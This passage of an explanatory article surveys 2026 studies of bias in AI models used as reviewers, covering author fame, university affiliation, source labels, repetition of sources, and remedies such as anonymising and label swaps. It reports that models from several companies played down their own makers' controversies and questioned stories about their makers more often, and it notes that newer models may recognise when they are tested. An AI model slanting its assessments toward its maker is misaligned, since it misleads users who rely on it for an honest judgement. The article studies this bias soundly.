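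An unexpected position can also be a reason for more trust, as when a company admits a fault in its own product. In an earlier, exploratory test by Loi, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned this way once. When an argument for loosening Germany's limit on public debt was attributed to a politician known for strict budgets, the model raised the argument's score from 0.65 to 0.75. In another conversation, it lowered the score of an argument for keeping the limit, from 0.65 to 0.60, because the supposed author's party usually favours spending. Within each conversation, the model saw the sources one after another, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. Still, readers can't correct for a reviewer that treats surprise sometimes as evidence of honesty and sometimes as a flaw without saying why.

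*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to source in models that play invented people reading posts by Spanish party leaders. Naming the leader made the models agree less with the post and find it more offensive, regardless of the topic or the leader. This is weaker evidence about how models review, because a model that plays a partisan may only be imitating partisans well.

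### Famous authors

Zhao and colleagues, who had found a small advantage for prestigious authors in the human reviews at ICLR 2026, also gave 600 of the submissions to five AI models. Each model rated each paper four times, once with no author line and once each with the author described as a researcher with few publications, a mid-career researcher, and a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. In every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points on the 0–10 scale between the least and the most eminent author. Claude Opus 5's ratings rose by 0.5 points.

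A half-point difference in a model's ratings means more than the same difference in a person's, because the models' ratings clustered near the middle of the scale. Papers that people rated 2.7 on average got 4.3 to 5.6 from the models, and papers that people rated 6.4 got 5.7 to 6.5. The size of the effect is uncertain, since Zhao and colleagues report an average gap of 0.32 in one comparison and 0.18 in another for the same set-up. But the gap was positive in every version they tried.

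Giving the models more text did little to reduce the gap. It averaged 0.39 when they saw only the abstract, 0.32 when they also saw the introduction, and 0.32 when they saw the whole main body. The medical trials gave some reason to think that people rely less on the source when they have a full manuscript, but these models still gave about as much credit for fame when they had the methods and results.

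In *Prestige over merit*, Howell and colleagues ran many more trials on a single older model, GPT-4o-mini. They credited each of ten papers from the journal *PNAS* to 40 invented authors at four real universities, two famous (Harvard and Stanford) and two nearby but little known (Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus). The model played both an editor and a specialist reviewer, and gave 402,500 responses, including repeats.

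Papers from the little-known universities scored about 1.0% lower for quality when the model played the editor and 0.6% lower when it played the reviewer. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences. Naming any author made the reviewer 1.7 percentage points less likely to recommend rejection, about a quarter of the average rate of 6.7%. These differences are small, and the researchers could detect them only because they had so many responses. They might be larger for ordinary submissions, because all ten papers had already passed review at a leading journal and few were near the point of rejection.

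To look for a cause, the team asked another OpenAI model to write 8,000 CVs for the same invented people. That model gave tenure far more often to those at Harvard and Stanford, although tenure is actually more common at universities that do less research. The models thus seem to have learned to overestimate what a famous affiliation implies, and a reviewer that does this will give affiliation too much weight even where some weight is reasonable.

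### When the argument is on the page, and when it isn't

One experiment found that source labels affected AI models' ratings less than people's. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 Americans 32 news comments each, half of which contained a logical fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. Each of four groups saw a different label, which attributed the comments to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. A fifth group saw no label. Participants rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5, as did GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

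People rated the fallacious comments 2.40 without a label and 3.35 when they thought a human had written them. The label "Human with AI assistance" had about the same effect (3.37), but ratings stayed near the unlabelled level under the two labels that gave AI the main role. Ratings of the sound comments hardly changed. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels after correction for multiple comparisons.

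The models' ratings were steady across source labels, but they didn't judge the comments better than people did. People gave sound comments an average rating of about 3.8, so without a label they rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones. The gap was 1.24 points for Gemini, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude. All three models also reported more confidence than people did.

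The labels in this experiment may also have been too bland to affect a model. They gave the type of author, but nothing about the author's fame, politics or interests. And because a fallacy is visible in the text, knowing who the author is adds little.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied the opposite case, in which a reader has only the source to judge by. They gave 13 models with downloadable weights two tables with conflicting information about a fictional person, company or place, such as different headquarters for the same company. Then they measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed each table to a source. The sources were also invented, so the models couldn't draw on what they had learned about real ones.

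The models consistently ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. When two answers are otherwise equally plausible, it is reasonable to trust a civil registry over a random user, though Schuster and colleagues note that governments can be captured and that individuals are sometimes the better witnesses. The sources didn't include companies, so the ranking doesn't show where an AI developer would fall.

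Repetition overturned the ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice, every model moved towards it and away from the government's, by about 30 percentage points on average, although the second copy contained no new evidence. When a single table named two users who agreed, which is some new evidence, the models moved by only about 6 points. This is a serious weakness for anyone who asks a model to weigh what the web says about an AI safety claim, since many articles can rest on one press release.

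### Should a model ignore sources or weigh them openly?

Loi objects to reducing source bias by training models to ignore sources altogether, and regards this as a substantive policy, not a neutral one, that suits only some claims. A proof is valid whoever wrote it, but most of what a model reads is testimony it can't verify, and the speaker's expertise and interests are evidence of whether that testimony is true.

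On this view, the fault in current models is that they have no stated rule for when the source should matter. In the exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4 ended one conversation by saying that an argument's strength doesn't depend on who makes it, and another by stressing the importance of considering the source. Either principle can be right, depending on the claim, but the model never explained when to apply each.

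Loi therefore wants an "epistemic constitution", public rules for how models form judgements, which people can inspect and dispute. It would require a model to separate three questions that the written evaluations mix together: how good the reasoning is, how credible the source is on this subject, and whether the source really said it. The model would judge the checkable part of a claim without regard to the source, weigh the source for the rest, and show which part is which. For a lab's safety report, this comes close to scoring the methods before learning the source.

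Loi also considers a stricter alternative, in which designers write down in advance when expertise or an admission against interest should count. Loi doubts that they could, because the harm people face for speaking against their own side varies by setting, and prefers to let the model reason about each case. But a model that judges this harm case by case has more room to excuse a source it favours, and users would find a fixed rule easier to check. Requiring models to show their reasons helps only as far as those reasons match what actually produced the score, and Loi admits this can't be assumed. The constitution is still a proposal, and Loi has not tested whether any training method could make a model follow it.

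### A model asked about its own maker

Someone who asks Claude to assess an Anthropic risk report, or ChatGPT to assess OpenAI's, is using a reviewer made by the company that wrote the report. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) measured how much this matters for bad news. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, 25 kinds of question about them, such as whether the story was accurate or whether it justified a boycott or more regulation. Judge models then scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story.

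A raw comparison would be misleading because some companies have worse scandals than others and some models are more favourable in general. Finke and Casper therefore adjusted for the story, the model, the question and the judge, and estimated how much more favourable models were when a story was about their own maker. An estimate of 1 would mean that models were as favourable as possible to their maker and as unfavourable as possible to every other company.

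| Company | Favouritism towards own maker | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down their makers' controversies, but found no evidence that models from Alibaba, Meta and Google did. The shift was about 0.6 points on the judges' five-point scale for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI. A user reading one answer would not notice a shift of that size. The measure is relative, so a company's figure would also rise if rivals' models were unusually hard on it.

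In one of the most favourable answers, Claude Opus 4.7 read about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and advised making no significant change. Claude models also questioned whether a story was genuine more often when it was about Anthropic (22% of answers) than when it was about another company (9%). However, only Claude models sometimes pointed out that Anthropic had made them and told the user to allow for it.

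Finke and Casper don't know why models favour their makers. They suggest that a company may have trained this in deliberately or caused it by accident, for instance by training on its employees' writing, or that a model may have developed it by itself. At all four companies, the newest models showed the least favouritism, which could mean that the problem is fading or that newer models more often recognise when they are being tested. The study used only bad news, so it doesn't show whether models also overrate their makers' good news, such as a report that a new system is safe.

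### What a user can do

The simplest step is to delete the names before the model reads the report, so that it can't react to them. Howell and colleagues recommend this over telling the model to be fair, citing other studies in which such instructions had shallow or unstable effects. In their own experiment, however, GPT-4o-mini identified who really wrote six of the ten papers from the text alone, because earlier versions had circulated before its training ended. It stopped only after the team reworded the titles and abstracts. A model that can search the web could find out who wrote any published paper, so the user should switch search off as well.

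Anonymity may not make the verdicts more accurate. In the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, the models' ratings correlated at about 0.35 with the human ratings whether or not the models saw a description of the author. Human ratings are an imperfect standard, but the study had no other. As with human reviewers, deleting names also does little for a lab's report on its own unreleased model. A user could still have the model score the methods first, then reveal the source in a new session and ask how likely the conclusion is, though none of these experiments tested that sequence.

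A user can also run the label-swap exercise on a model, giving it the report under several names and comparing the scores instead of imagining a reaction to each. Each version needs a fresh session, because a model's previous verdict can influence the next one. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models committed to a view on a moral dilemma far more often when the prompt presented it as their own past judgement, though the effect was much weaker in newer models.

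The swap takes many runs because a model's scores vary by chance. If their standard deviation is 0.8 points, the user needs about 40 runs under each name, by the formula used earlier for human reviewers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.5, the size Claude Opus 5 showed for famous authors. The names must also be plausible. If a report describes Claude's internal tests but is labeled as Google's, the model may lower the score because the label is implausible, as GPT-6 Sol apparently did with CODEPINK. And because the gap in Loi's test depended on the argument, a model that shows no bias on one report may still show it on the next. Researchers in all these experiments used swapped labels to measure bias, and did not test whether people who make the swap reach better verdicts.

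Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers to use models from more than one company, or none, on politically charged subjects. They did not test this remedy, but their results support leaving out a lab's own model when the question is about that lab. A mixed panel can't remove a bias that its members share. Germani and Spitale tested four models from four companies in three countries, and all four rated text lower when it was attributed to a person from China. Most of the models in the Zhao simulation rewarded fame, including models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

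Schuster and colleagues tested two remedies for the effect of repetition. Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Retraining a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer the same way whether or not a table appeared twice worked better. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, it cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. Most users can't retrain the model they rely on, but they can delete duplicate reports of the same announcement before asking it to weigh the evidence.
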